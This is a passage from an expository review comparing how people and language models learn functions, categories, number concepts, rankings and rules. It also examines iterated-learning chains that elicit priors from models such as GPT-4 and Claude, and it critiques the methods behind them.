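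The comparison does not show which property of the tasks mattered. Lines make up almost 99% of the hand-made collection but only 75% of the other, and the plots included quadratic and cubic functions. Training on the hand-made collection might have worked as well if a quarter of its functions had been curves. The collections also differ in their slopes, intercepts, noise and spacing of inputs. To test whether the realism of the tasks matters, researchers would have to match the proportions of lines and curves and vary the rest.

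It is also unclear what the language model's tasks represent. Jagadish and colleagues compared them with 60 real datasets and found similar proportions of each type of function. But they began their prompts by saying that a psychologist wanted to run a function-learning experiment, so the tasks may reflect descriptions of such experiments in the model's training data as well as real relationships, such as the one between calories and weight.

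### Categories with the same method

Jagadish and colleagues used the same method for categories. They had Claude 2 generate tasks, such as sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy by their sodium, fat and protein, and trained a transformer on them. They then tested the transformer on Shepard's six types of category. The table gives its average error rates over 15 blocks of 16 trials, along with those of a transformer trained only on categories with straight boundaries.

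| Type | People | ERMI | Straight boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2.0% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| II | 5.7% | 8.9% | 40.9% |
| III | 10.2% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| IV | 11.2% | 8.3% | 14.3% |
| V | 12.1% | 8.9% | 28.8% |
| VI | 20.5% | 11.7% | 42.0% |

The practice tasks again made a large difference. A transformer trained only on tasks with straight boundaries hardly learned Types II and VI, whose categories no straight boundary can separate. ERMI's results were much closer to people's overall, and Type I was likewise the easiest for it and Type VI the hardest.

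In Jagadish and colleagues' figures, ERMI matches the human order of difficulty only for the easiest and hardest types, although they say that it follows that order. Its errors on Types II to V are nearly equal, and it made slightly more errors on Type II than on Type IV. It therefore doesn't reproduce people's advantage on Type II, the most informative part of the pattern. For these simulations, they had also adjusted how randomly each model answers to bring its errors closer to people's.

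ERMI did better on some other tests. When it categorized seven new objects, its answers leaned the same way as people's for six of them and were evenly split on the seventh. With practice, it also relied more on individual examples, as people do. But it was practically tied with an older Bayesian model of categorization at predicting people's individual choices on Shepard's first four types. Each model was the best predictor for roughly four people in ten.

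Networks trained from scratch can also reproduce part of the human order of difficulty. Types I, II and VI are *parities* of one, two and three features, meaning that the category depends on whether an odd or even number of those features is present. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that networks have difficulty learning complex parities even when the parities predict the answer well and training data are plentiful. The increase in difficulty from Type I to II to VI may therefore be weaker evidence of a human-like prior than the comparison between Types II and IV.

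### Composing functions

A learner can also combine functions it has learned separately. In *Compositional learning of functions in humans and machines*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) showed 117 people cars passing through factory units. Each unit changed one part of a car, or left the car alone if the change did not apply. One unit might add an oval window and another might paint windows green. If the window is added first, it gets painted green, but if the painting unit comes first, the window stays unpainted. People learned each unit from a few examples, then had to build the car that would come out of two units in a row, without having seen any units combined.

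They got 95% of the single units and 87% of the combinations right. Their accuracy did not differ reliably between combinations in which the first unit enabled the second, blocked it or did neither. Most of their mistakes came from applying only one of the units or both in the wrong order.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small transformer on 50,000 practice tasks, each with two new functions. It was 98% correct on functions that were absent from training but came from the same generator. It was 82% correct on a held-out half of the function sets used in the experiment, close to people's 86%, but its answers did not show the variety of mistakes that people made.

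They then trained it further on people's answers to the other half, along with 2,000 artificial tasks in which they sometimes reversed the order of the two functions. The table shows the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each version of the transformer gave to people's answers on the held-out half.

| Training | Probability of people's answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks only | 6% | 82% |
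| With people's answers | 16% | 83% |
| With people's answers and artificial errors | 20% | 89% |

Training the transformer on people's answers made it much better at predicting how people answer, but barely changed its accuracy. Comparing only accuracy would therefore have missed most of the difference between the transformer and people. The held-out functions came from the same game and used the same car parts, so the improvement was shown only for new combinations of familiar material.

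## Language models given the same examples as people

Large language models can predict a function's output from a few examples in a prompt. Psychologists' tasks convert easily to this format because a pair of bar lengths becomes a pair of numbers. For example, a researcher could put the training trials from the arousal task into a prompt and ask the model for the response to an amount of 100.

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study in which people and a language model extrapolated the same functions from the same examples. Jagadish and colleagues came closest, but their learner was a small transformer trained on tasks that Claude 2 had written, not Claude 2 itself. Researchers have tested language models on functions without a human comparison, and have compared them directly with people on numbers, categories, rankings and rules.

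### What a model expects before it sees any data

Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, measured the expectations of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They asked it for the output at the first of 20 evenly spaced inputs, added its answer to the prompt as if it were an observation, and asked about the next input. If each answer is a random draw from the model's predictions, the 20 answers together are one function drawn from its in-context prior:

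p(y₁, y₂, …, y₂₀) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(y₂₀ | y₁, …, y₁₉)

GPT-3 tended to produce increasing functions with positive outputs, and its intercepts centred on zero. People show the same two tendencies.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then tried to overwrite this prior without changing the model's weights. Their prompts described up to five machines, each with its own linear function and five examples. The slopes were around −2 and the intercepts around −100, the opposite of GPT-3's original prior. After two machines, the prior favored decreasing functions with negative outputs, and after three, its intercepts had moved to about −100. People in Li and colleagues' study also carried expectations from one function to the next, although their answers shifted only modestly after ten graphs.

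Even on the first machine, GPT-3 predicted as well as a Bayesian linear regression, or slightly better. The regression was easy to beat because its prior for the intercept had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gave almost no probability to an intercept of −100.

### Learning curves against an ideal learner

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues drew functions from Gaussian processes, so they knew the true prior. Half the functions came from RBF kernels, which produce smooth functions, and half from Matérn ½ kernels, which produce jagged ones because the correlation between outputs falls as exp(−d/ℓ) with the distance d between inputs. The length scale ℓ was either 1 or 8 for each kernel. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 or 32 billion weights up to 49 noisy examples in a prompt and asked for the output at a new input.

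As the models saw more examples, their errors approached those of a Gaussian process with the correct kernel, which is in principle the ideal learner for these functions. Their errors were also well below the expected error of a rule that repeats the output of the nearest example. The two larger models did better than the smallest but no differently from each other.

Beating the nearest-example rule is weak evidence that the models learned the functions, because a learner that ignored the inputs and always answered zero, the functions' average, would do at least as well as the rule. According to the paper, the functions and the noise both had a variance of 0.001, so always answering zero would give an expected squared error of 0.002. The rule's expected error is at least that large because it copies the noise in the example it repeats. The models' closeness to the ideal learner is better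 evidence. On functions with short length scales, the models made smaller errors than the Gaussian process after a few examples. No learner can do better on average than one with the right prior and noise level, so either this was chance or the Gaussian process was an imperfect reference.

All the inputs came from a single range, 0 to 29, so the test was mostly interpolation. After 49 random examples, a new input falls outside the range those examples cover only 4% of the time, and when it does, it is usually by less than one unit.

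*Large Language Models Are Good In-Context Function Learners* (Voudouris, Akata and Schulz, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, also had no human participants. It found that Llama models learn smooth functions more accurately than rough ones and described this as human-like. But smooth functions are also easier for an ideal learner, so we can learn little about the models' priors from this resemblance.

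### Why a smooth learner can look rough

Akata and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' priors by adapting the method used to infer people's priors from their predictions. They looked for the kernel that made the models' answers most probable. For functions of one input, Matérn ½ fitted best and the RBF kernel worst, regardless of model size or whether the functions were smooth or rough. Gemma and Llama models showed the same pattern. This would make language models different from people, who seem to favour smooth functions.

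A control experiment casts doubt on that conclusion. Akata and colleagues used the same method to score the predictions of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, the ideal learner for smooth functions. These predictions were also much more probable under the Matérn ½ kernel than under the RBF kernel, so the measure made a learner known to expect smooth functions look as if it expected rough ones.

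Akata and colleagues blame the wider posteriors that rough kernels produce. If a kernel predicts an output of m with a standard deviation of s, the score for an answer ŷ is

log score = −ln s − (ŷ − m)²/2s² − 0.92

Suppose a smooth and a rough kernel predict the same m, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5. An answer exactly at m scores higher under the smooth kernel, but an answer that misses m by 0.3 scores much higher under the rough one. The last two columns of the table apply the correction that Akata and colleagues used, which adds the same extra variance (0.09 in this example) to every kernel's predictions.

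| Distance of answer from m | Smooth | Rough | Smooth, corrected | Rough, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.38 | −0.23 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | −0.25 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
| 0.3 | −3.12 | −0.41 | −0.22 | −0.51 |

A learner that expects smooth functions but gives slightly noisy answers can therefore appear to expect rough ones until the correction allows for the noise. The scoring kernels also had an output variance of 1, a thousand times that of the actual functions, so their predictions could differ from the ideal learner's even when both sets of predictions were smooth.

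For some functions, the correction made the language models' answers more probable under smoother kernels. RBF kernels with short length scales still fitted the answers better than those with long ones. The models therefore seem to treat distant examples as fairly uninformative, but the evidence no longer shows that they expect jagged functions. In the kernel study by Wilson and colleagues, people made the opposite mistake and relied too much on distant data. However, the people and the models learned different functions, so this contrast is only suggestive.

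Akata and colleagues also report that the models favour smoother functions when there are more inputs, because the RBF kernel fitted best for functions of three or four inputs. The width of the posteriors could explain this result too. With four inputs, the 8-billion-weight model's answers to smooth functions had an average score of −0.88 under Matérn ½ and −0.75 under the RBF kernel. An answer at the centre of each kernel's prior, a bell curve with a variance of 1, would score −0.92. The examples had therefore barely narrowed either posterior, and almost any answers near zero would have given the RBF kernel a small advantage because its posterior was slightly narrower.

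### Moving the prior by fine-tuning

Akata and colleagues then trained the models further on smooth functions from the kernel that had fitted the models' answers worst, an RBF kernel with a length scale of 8. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the correct outputs. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers and receives a higher reward the closer they are to the correct outputs. The table gives the average log score, without the correction, of the models' answers under the training kernel before and after 2,000 steps of training.

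| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8 billion, rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14 billion, smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14 billion, rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

On smooth functions, both methods moved the smaller model's answers towards the training kernel but barely changed the larger model's. On rough functions, supervised training made both models' answers less probable under this kernel. Akata and colleagues suspect that supervised training fitted the models too closely to the training functions, while reinforcement learning taught them something more general.

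Large misses dominate these averages, so a model that answers less erratically will score higher, and a higher score alone does not show that the model has a new prior. When Akata and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model, its answers became more probable under every kernel, which they attribute to less noise. Fine-tuning did reduce the prediction errors of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, so that model at least learned these functions better.

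### Wording, order and distant inputs

The labels on two quantities affect what relationship people expect between them. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, found a similar effect in seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5. They showed the models a few points from a function and varied only what the prompt said about it. The models' predictions were closer to the true function when the prompt named the correct family, such as a sine wave or a quadratic, and worse when it named a wrong one.

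A model's predictions fit the given points better when it predicted each output in a separate query than when it listed all the outputs at once. The order of the examples also affected the final predictions. A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel gives the same posterior whatever the order of the examples, so these models were not simply combining a fixed prior with the data. An in-context prior therefore depends on the prompt and procedure as well as the model.

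In one set of extrapolation tests, Lei and Cooper also gave a model two points with inputs between −5 and 5 and asked it to predict outputs for inputs from 10 to 10,000. Even without any examples, the models' answers formed patterns, such as a straight line or a steady rise. These patterns differed from model to model and could persist at the distant inputs, and the models could not always describe them in words. Lei and Cooper tested no people, and experiments with people rarely test inputs so far beyond the training range, so it is unclear whether people would extrapolate the same way.

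### The number game

In the number game, which Joshua Tenenbaum introduced in 1999, people see a few numbers that belong to an unknown concept and judge which other numbers from 1 to 100 belong to it. After seeing 2, 4 and 6, for example, someone might accept all even numbers, or only numbers close to the examples.

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini 255 sets of one to four examples from an existing dataset of human judgments. The model judged every number from 1 to 100 ten times for each set. In the human data, at least nine people had judged each number.

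They compared both with a Bayesian model whose concepts are either mathematical rules, such as "multiples of 5", or intervals, such as "20 to 30". The prior gives the rules a total probability of λ, the *rule bias*, and the intervals the remaining 1 − λ. If a concept h contains |h| numbers, including all n examples, the likelihood is

p(examples | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

Small concepts therefore gain an advantage that grows with each example. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two from 2 to 64. The single example 8 favours the powers of two over the even numbers by 50/6, or about 8 to 1, and the pair 2 and 8 favours them by about 69 to 1. The model judges a new number by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that contain it.

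The best-fitting rule bias was 0.9 for people and 1.0 for o1-mini. At 1.0 the prior excludes intervals, which agrees with o1-mini's answers to examples such as 10 and 3. People were less likely to accept numbers further from the examples, while o1-mini showed no such gradual decline. But Bazigaran and Sohn report no margin of error for either value, and 0.9 is already a strong preference for rules.

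The larger difference appeared with a single example. When the only example was 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted little besides 15. With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

Bazigaran and Sohn looked for the cause by changing one part of the Bayesian model at a time. The table shows how far each version's predictions were from the answers, where 0 means identical.

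| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Rule bias of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Fitted settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No advantage for small concepts | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the concept with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version in the last row, which has no prior, described o1-mini best. It also explains the answers to single examples. After seeing 15, the interval that contains only 15 has the highest likelihood, which is 1. The fitted rule bias of 1.0 is harder to interpret because it comes from a version that described o1-mini less well.

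Other explanations are possible. With only minimal instructions, o1-mini may have interpreted the task as checking whether a number was among the examples. The human answers are also averages over several people. If each person chose a single concept, but not all chose the same one, the average would still look as if everyone had weighed many concepts. Ten runs of one model may not vary the way different people do.

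The other language models that Bazigaran and Sohn tried, including DeepSeek-V3 and a small Llama model, gave less systematic answers than o1-mini. All of these models date from 2024, so current models may not show the same failure with single examples.

### Which features define a category

Jagadish and colleagues tested Claude 2 directly on Shepard's six types of category. They described the shapes in words, such as "Big Black Square", and told the model after each answer whether it was right. Its errors did not follow the human order of difficulty. So a language model can write tasks that produce fairly human-like learning without learning that way itself. But Claude 2 read about the shapes while people saw them, which may have made some features more noticeable than others.

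*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) studies how language models work out what examples have in common. The researchers gave lists of four words from the same category, such as sports, to five models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. The models then assigned more probability to other members of the category. The researchers averaged the numerical representations of the four words and looked for a formula that used this average to predict how the list changed the model's internal state. One fixed formula that strengthened some features and weakened others worked for many categories, including ones not used to fit it. A more flexible formula, which could weight the features differently for each list, did no better.

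This suggests that the models have a general bias toward some kinds of features over others, such as whether a word names a bird over what its second letter is. Such a bias would work like a prior over categories. The order of the words also strongly affected the models' internal states. Lepori and colleagues used mostly familiar categories and did not compare the models' generalizations with people's.

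### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t*, compared how people learn with how language models learn from examples in the prompt and through changes to their weights. The task used an invented ranking of Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy by chess skill. In training, learners judged whether statements about neighbours in the ranking were true or false, and each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test covered every pair in both orders, so only 8 of its 40 statements had appeared in training.

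The 72 people in the study saw each training statement 20 times. Three language models with about 70 billion weights (one from DeepSeek and two Llama models) learned the same statements by fine-tuning. In a separate test, the same models received the statements and correct answers in the prompt. People needed about ten repetitions to reach 90% accuracy on the training statements, while the models needed two with the prompt and 35 with fine-tuning. The speed of fine-tuning depends on its settings, so comparing how people and models generalize is more informative than comparing how fast they learn.

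Fine-tuned models answered every training statement correctly but were no better than chance when the names appeared in reverse order. They did better on pairs that were further apart in the ranking, especially the top and bottom names. Overall, they got 79% of the test right when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it put Presley higher. People scored 90% and 86%. Models given the statements in the prompt generalized better than fine-tuned ones but less well than people, even when the models reasoned step by step.

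The human figures exclude 18 people who did not learn the training statements well enough. Han and McClelland conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than people, but the overall scores barely support this. Putting Presley above Einstein lowered accuracy by about six points in the fine-tuned models and five in people. Only the models' drop was statistically reliable, but there were many more model runs than people.

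Afterwards, 37 of the 54 remaining people reported keeping the whole ranking in mind during the test. They were about ten percentage points more accurate than the others. Some may have formed the ranking because they had learned the statements well, so this does not prove that the ranking made them more accurate. But when Han and McClelland gave a Llama model the complete ranking in its prompt, it also answered almost perfectly. The models had failed to assemble that ranking from the separate statements.

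What a model learned before can determine whether it generalizes better from learning in the prompt or in the weights. Han and McClelland's models, which had already trained on large amounts of text, generalized better from the prompt. The small transformers that Geerts and colleagues trained on rankings showed the opposite pattern.

### Finding rules for lists

In list-function tasks, learners see how a hidden rule changes some lists of numbers and must apply it to a new list. For example, if 7, 2, 7, 91, 19, 19, 5, 44 becomes 91, 44, 19, 7, 5, 2, the rule might be to remove duplicates and sort the remaining numbers from largest to smallest. In *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction*, Parab, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 100 such rules for which researchers had already measured human performance.

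When GPT-4o and Codex wrote a program directly from the examples, they learned clearly fewer rules than people. Parab and colleagues then had a language model propose 64 possible rules in words, condense them to eight, write programs for each and revise the programs that failed on the examples. As the number of examples grew, this system learned rules at about the same rate as people, but a single prediction could require 257 calls to the model.

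The system and people may have considered different rules even when they were equally accurate. A language model checked the proposed rules and summaries, and judged that in nearly 3,000 trials none of them matched the intended rule. The final program still gave the right answer on the new list in 37% of these trials. The system may have found the intended rule later in some cases, and a different rule that gave the same answer in others.

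A model trained to find correct rules does not necessarily answer as people do. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025), researchers fine-tuned one language model on people's answers and another on the correct answers. The model trained on correct answers was more accurate by the last quarter of the task, but its answers correlated poorly with people's. The model trained on people's answers predicted human responses it had not seen, and the rises and falls in people's average accuracy as they learned.

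## Language models in iterated learning chains

A prompted language model is in some ways a convenient learner for an iterated learning chain. If each step is a separate conversation, the model can't remember its earlier answers, whereas a person who answers every step of a chain might. Every answer comes from the same weights, so all members of the chain have the same prior. But the convergence proof also requires learners to sample from their posterior, and it is less clear that language models do this.

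Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, built such chains with OpenAI's GPT-4. They used three kinds of task already studied with chains of people: the strength of causes, proportions, and everyday quantities. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 steps. They told the model to answer with a single number and set its temperature to 1, so that it picked each word at random with the probability it had assigned to that word.

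### From one predicted lifespan to the next

The lifespan chains followed the procedure that Lewandowsky and colleagues used with people. In one example, the model predicts that a 20-year-old man will live to 65. The computer then draws a random age up to 65, in this case 51, and the model predicts that a 51-year-old man will live to 78. The answer at the twelfth step counts as one draw from the model's prior, so 100 chains give 100 draws.

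The random age stands for the assumption that we are equally likely to meet a man at any point in his life. If he lives to age L, each age up to L then has a probability of about 1/L. A sampler who learns that he is now t years old should therefore choose L with probability

p(L | t) ∝ p(L)/L, for L of at least t

and the chain should end at p(L), the prior.

GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six everyday quantities: lifespans, film takings, film running times, poem lengths, pharaohs' reigns and cake baking times. Zhu and Griffiths judged this by eye because they had the human results only as published graphs. The lifespan chains settled after two steps, but the film takings chains took 11, close to the full length of 12.

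The distributions differed most for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. People overestimate them, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, while GPT-4's answers were more realistic.

In the 2025 conference version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths add that GPT-4's priors often varied less than people's. This could be because the model is more certain, or because it gives its best guess rather than a random draw, which the prompts may have encouraged by asking for a single prediction. A model that predicts 78 for every man under 75 would produce almost nothing but 78s, even if it assigned substantial probability to deaths at 60 or 90. The human chains may also have varied more because they came from 35 people, who presumably differed in what they knew.

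### Testing the prior on new judgments

The causal task reused the protein and gene problem that Yeung and Griffiths had given to people, again with 16 DNA fragments in each group. The chains started from four combinations of weak and strong causes and settled by the seventh or eighth step. The resulting priors looked much like the human ones, both for this cover story and for the four others.

Zhu and Griffiths then collected separate judgments from GPT-4, with 8, 16 or 32 fragments in each group. They compared these judgments with the average predictions of three Bayesian models that differed only in their priors. One prior was uniform, one gave more weight to a single strong cause, and one came from the chains. Errors in the table are root-mean-square differences on a scale from 0 to 1.

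| Protein's effect | Measure | Uniform | Single strong cause | From the chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches genes on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Switches genes on | Error | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Switches genes off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Switches genes off | Error | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The chains' prior had the smallest error in three of the four comparisons, but its lead was narrow for proteins that switch genes on, and the uniform prior did slightly better for proteins that switch genes off. Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's prior for causes. But the uniform prior, which contains no information, predicted GPT-4's judgments almost as well, so the results support only the weaker conclusion that the chains captured something about how GPT-4 judges causes.

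They also ran chains on three future events, about which GPT-4 tended to give vague answers when asked directly. For superhuman AI, each prompt named a year by which AI might reach human level and asked when it might surpass people in all areas. The year in the next prompt was then drawn at random between 2024 and the model's answer. At the end of the chains, the median answers were 2042 for superhuman AI, 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars.

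These dates are probably not a prior. Suppose a model has no prior over when these events will happen and always adds ten years to the year in the prompt. On average, the random draw halves the distance from 2024 and the model then adds ten years, so the chain settles at an average of 2044. That is 20 years after 2024, twice the gap the model puts between the two events. The procedure gives a prior over dates only if the model assigns equal probability to the first event happening at any time before the second.

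### How copying can look like a prior

For proportions, Zhu and Griffiths gave GPT-4 the number of heads in ten coin flips and prompted it to predict the number in 100 flips of the same coin. They then used the predicted proportion as the probability of heads to generate the next ten flips. Over the 12 steps, the predictions moved towards the extremes until most were close to 0 or 100. If these predictions reflect GPT-4's prior, that prior strongly favors coins that land the same way almost every time.

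Zhu and Griffiths say GPT-4's results for coins match human priors. However, they compared those results with chains in which people learned two names for an object, and with how often English texts use various phrases for probabilities, rather than with people's beliefs about coins. When Reali and Griffiths gave people coins, nine of ten families moved back towards an even split, whereas GPT-4's chains moved away from one.

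Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer another explanation. Suppose the model has no expectations about coins and simply repeats the proportion it sees, so that three heads in ten become a prediction of 30 in 100. This is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the proportion that makes the observed flips most probable. If x is the number of heads in one set of ten flips, the number in the next set follows

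next x ~ Binomial(10, x/10)

If a set contains no heads, the model predicts none and the computer produces none, at that step and every later one. Similarly, a set of ten heads is followed only by sets of ten heads. These two outcomes are *absorbing states*, which the chain can enter but never leave. Every other outcome has some chance of leading to one of them, so every chain eventually gets stuck in one.

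The starting proportion determines how often each outcome wins. The expected number of heads in the next set is 10 × x/10 = x, so across many chains the average never changes. If all the chains start with three heads, the average is still three at the end, when every chain has either ten heads or none:

10 × (share of chains at all heads) = 3

So 30% of the chains end at all heads and 70% at all tails. The table shows how they get there.

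| Sets of flips drawn | All heads | All tails | Still mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| 10 | 12% | 49% | 39% |
| 20 | 23% | 63% | 14% |
| 60 | 30% | 70% | 0% |

After 12 steps, about a third of the chains would still be mixed and the rest would be stuck at an extreme. This is roughly the U-shape that Zhu and Griffiths describe, and a model with no particular prior about coins would produce it.

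They list the coin chains as having converged after one step, although the predictions kept spreading towards the extremes. Their check would probably have missed this. The test they describe for the causal chains, the Mann–Whitney test, mainly detects whether one set of numbers tends to be higher than another. The coin chains started from proportions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which are symmetrical around one half, so the predictions could spread in both directions without becoming higher or lower overall.

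### Six models and the seed test

If models copy the data they are given, the end of the chain depends on the seed, but if they sample from their posterior, the seed's influence fades. Cui and Yu therefore started coin chains from every possible number of heads, using Zhu and Griffiths's prompts and six newer models.

| Model | Where the coin chains ended | Affected by the seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | All heads or all tails | Yes |
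| GPT-4o | Almost always all heads | No |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion weights) | Towards all tails | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Bell shape around one half | No |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Bell shape around one half | No |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion weights) | Mostly few heads | No |

GPT-4o mini failed the test. The share of its chains that ended at all heads followed the starting proportion, as it would if the model copied the proportion it saw. GPT-4o and Gemma passed, but Cui and Yu don't regard their results as priors either. GPT-4o avoided predicting zero heads, and Gemma avoided predicting all heads. If a model predicts a few heads after seeing none but otherwise copies the proportion, every chain eventually ends at all heads, because that is the only state it can't leave. Changing the answer to one of the eleven possible observations can therefore turn a U-shaped result into near-certainty that coins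 land heads.

Cui and Yu did not test the version of GPT-4 that Zhu and Griffiths had used, so they showed only that copying could explain the original result. Zhu and Griffiths's three starting proportions allow a direct check of this explanation. If GPT-4 copied, about 30% of the chains from the first seed should be moving toward all heads, 50% from the second and 70% from the third.

All six models passed the seed test on lifespans, and Cui and Yu infer that they were sampling. But the test is weak evidence of sampling here, because a model that copied would also pass. Given a man of 51, it would predict that he will die at 51, which is the maximum-likelihood answer. The next age would then lie between 1 and 51, so the chain would run down to 1 from any seed. We can rule out copying because the models gave sensible lifespans, but the seed test alone doesn't rule it out. The model that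 predicts 78 for every man under 75 would also pass the seed test.

The bell-shaped results for the two Claude models leave a similar doubt. A model could start out treating all proportions as equally likely and always answer with its average estimate, which is (x + 1)/12 after x heads in ten flips. Its answers would settle around one half from any seed, with a standard deviation of 0.22, while its actual prior has one of 0.29. A researcher who assumed that the model sampled its estimates instead of averaging them would infer a bell-shaped prior, with the parameter a at about 2.2 in the beta distribution that Reali and Griffiths used, when the true value is 1.

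### Whether the human results survive

Copying clearly does not explain people's coin chains. These chains started from seeds of nine heads and one tail, or the reverse, and moved back towards the middle. Copying would have taken about nine families in ten to the extreme nearer their seed.

The chains with two names are harder to interpret, because using one name per object is an absorbing state, which pure copying would also eventually reach. The evidence that people prefer regularity is therefore the speed of the change rather than the U-shape at the end. With pure copying, as in the coin calculation, variety would have fallen by a tenth in each generation and still been at 66% of its starting value after four generations. The students had no variety left by then.

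This is a reason to report a chain's speed as well as its end point. It also suggests a test that doesn't require a chain. Researchers could give a model every number of heads from zero to ten, many times each, and check whether its predictions vary like samples from a posterior or just repeat the proportion of heads.

### Chains without a consistent set of beliefs

Before Zhu and Griffiths turned to prompts, Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) had used chains on BERT, an earlier kind of language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. In *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, they repeatedly hid one randomly chosen word or word-fragment in a sentence and let BERT replace it, until the original sentence had no influence. The resulting sentences resembled BERT's training text, with a correlation of 0.75 between the two rankings of words by frequency, but used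 nouns and simpler structures more often. Some were odd, such as one about a woman who "grew up with three sisters and ten sisters". When 1,016 people rated sentences for naturalness on a 100-point scale, short sentences from the chains scored about 10 points lower than Wikipedia sentences.

BERT learns to predict each word from the others, but these predictions need not be consistent with one another. Predictions obtained by prompting a model can have the same problem. Suppose a model answers two yes-or-no questions. Given the first answer, it gives the same answer to the second question 90% of the time, but given the second answer, it gives the opposite answer to the first question 90% of the time. No single set of probabilities for the pair of answers could produce both patterns. A chain that repeatedly picks one of the two answers at random and redraws it given the other settles immediately,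 with the answers agreeing half the time. The model's predictions link the answers strongly but in opposite directions, so the chain's results wrongly suggest that the model treats the questions as unrelated.

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) explains that a chain of this kind has exactly one stationary distribution if every answer always has some chance of appearing, even when the model's answers are inconsistent with each other. The paper describes this distribution as a compromise between the model's separate predictions and reports that it was useful in practice. Convergence from every seed therefore doesn't show that the model has a consistent prior.

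Choi and colleagues also show that a model can sample poorly even when told exactly what to sample. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion weights for random whole numbers from 0 to 99, one at a time, and the results were far from uniform. Resampling the numbers in a chain brought the base model's results much closer to uniform. It helped less with the version trained to follow instructions, which had biases of its own. Most prompted models have had this training, so a temperature of 1 does not guarantee that a model's answers reflect its posterior probabilities.

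### Choosing between pictures

*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026) used a related procedure with images to test Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL. The image generator had ten sliders for each subject, such as one that adds a smile to a face. On each trial, the model saw two images that differed on one slider and picked the one that better fitted a description, such as "trustworthy". The chosen image stayed for the next trial, and the computer proposed a change to the next slider.

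The method assumes that if one image has weight π and the other π′ in the model's prior for trustworthy faces, the model picks the second with probability

π′ / (π + π′)

Under this assumption, each image eventually appears in the chain in proportion to its weight. Cherep and colleagues ran ten chains of 2,000 trials for each model and each of 23 descriptions.

On average across the four models, eyeglasses were the strongest cue to an intelligent, hardworking or serious face, and a smile was the strongest cue to a fun or trustworthy one, though some models differed. Claude, for example, tended to choose faces without glasses as trustworthy. All four models also set a slider labelled "East Asian" below its neutral point for attractive, trustworthy, intelligent and hardworking faces. Cherep and colleagues caution that such results reflect both the model and the image generator, and that they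 don't know whether such preferences affect other decisions.

Pairs of models agreed moderately about which features mark a photograph as authentic or manipulated, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.69. They agreed less about artistic qualities such as "cheap" or "experimental", with correlations between 0.07 and 0.30. So even recent models do not share a single prior that could be compared with people's.

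When Cherep and colleagues instead asked the models to rate single images, or to compare images along one slider with the others fixed, the inferred priors were flatter. They think the chains reveal more because the sliders can interact. But the inferred prior also depends on the response rule. If two images have weights of 3 and 1, a model that follows the assumed rule picks the first 75% of the time, while one that always picks the higher-weighted image picks it every time. A model that favors the higher-weighted image more than the rule assumes would therefore seem to have a sharper prior than it does. Cherep and colleagues did not test people, although the same procedure would work with them and give directly comparable results.

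None of these studies repeated the function chains of Kalish and colleagues with a language model. That would be a natural next experiment, because the human result is clear and a model couldn't easily match it by copying. A model that only reproduced its training pairs would preserve a decreasing line or a U-shape, whereas people turned nearly all such functions into increasing lines.

### Invented languages

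Several groups have also used language models to study how languages change, which was the original purpose of iterated learning. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists studies in which chains of models pass on invented languages, and others on how texts drift or how cooperation evolves.

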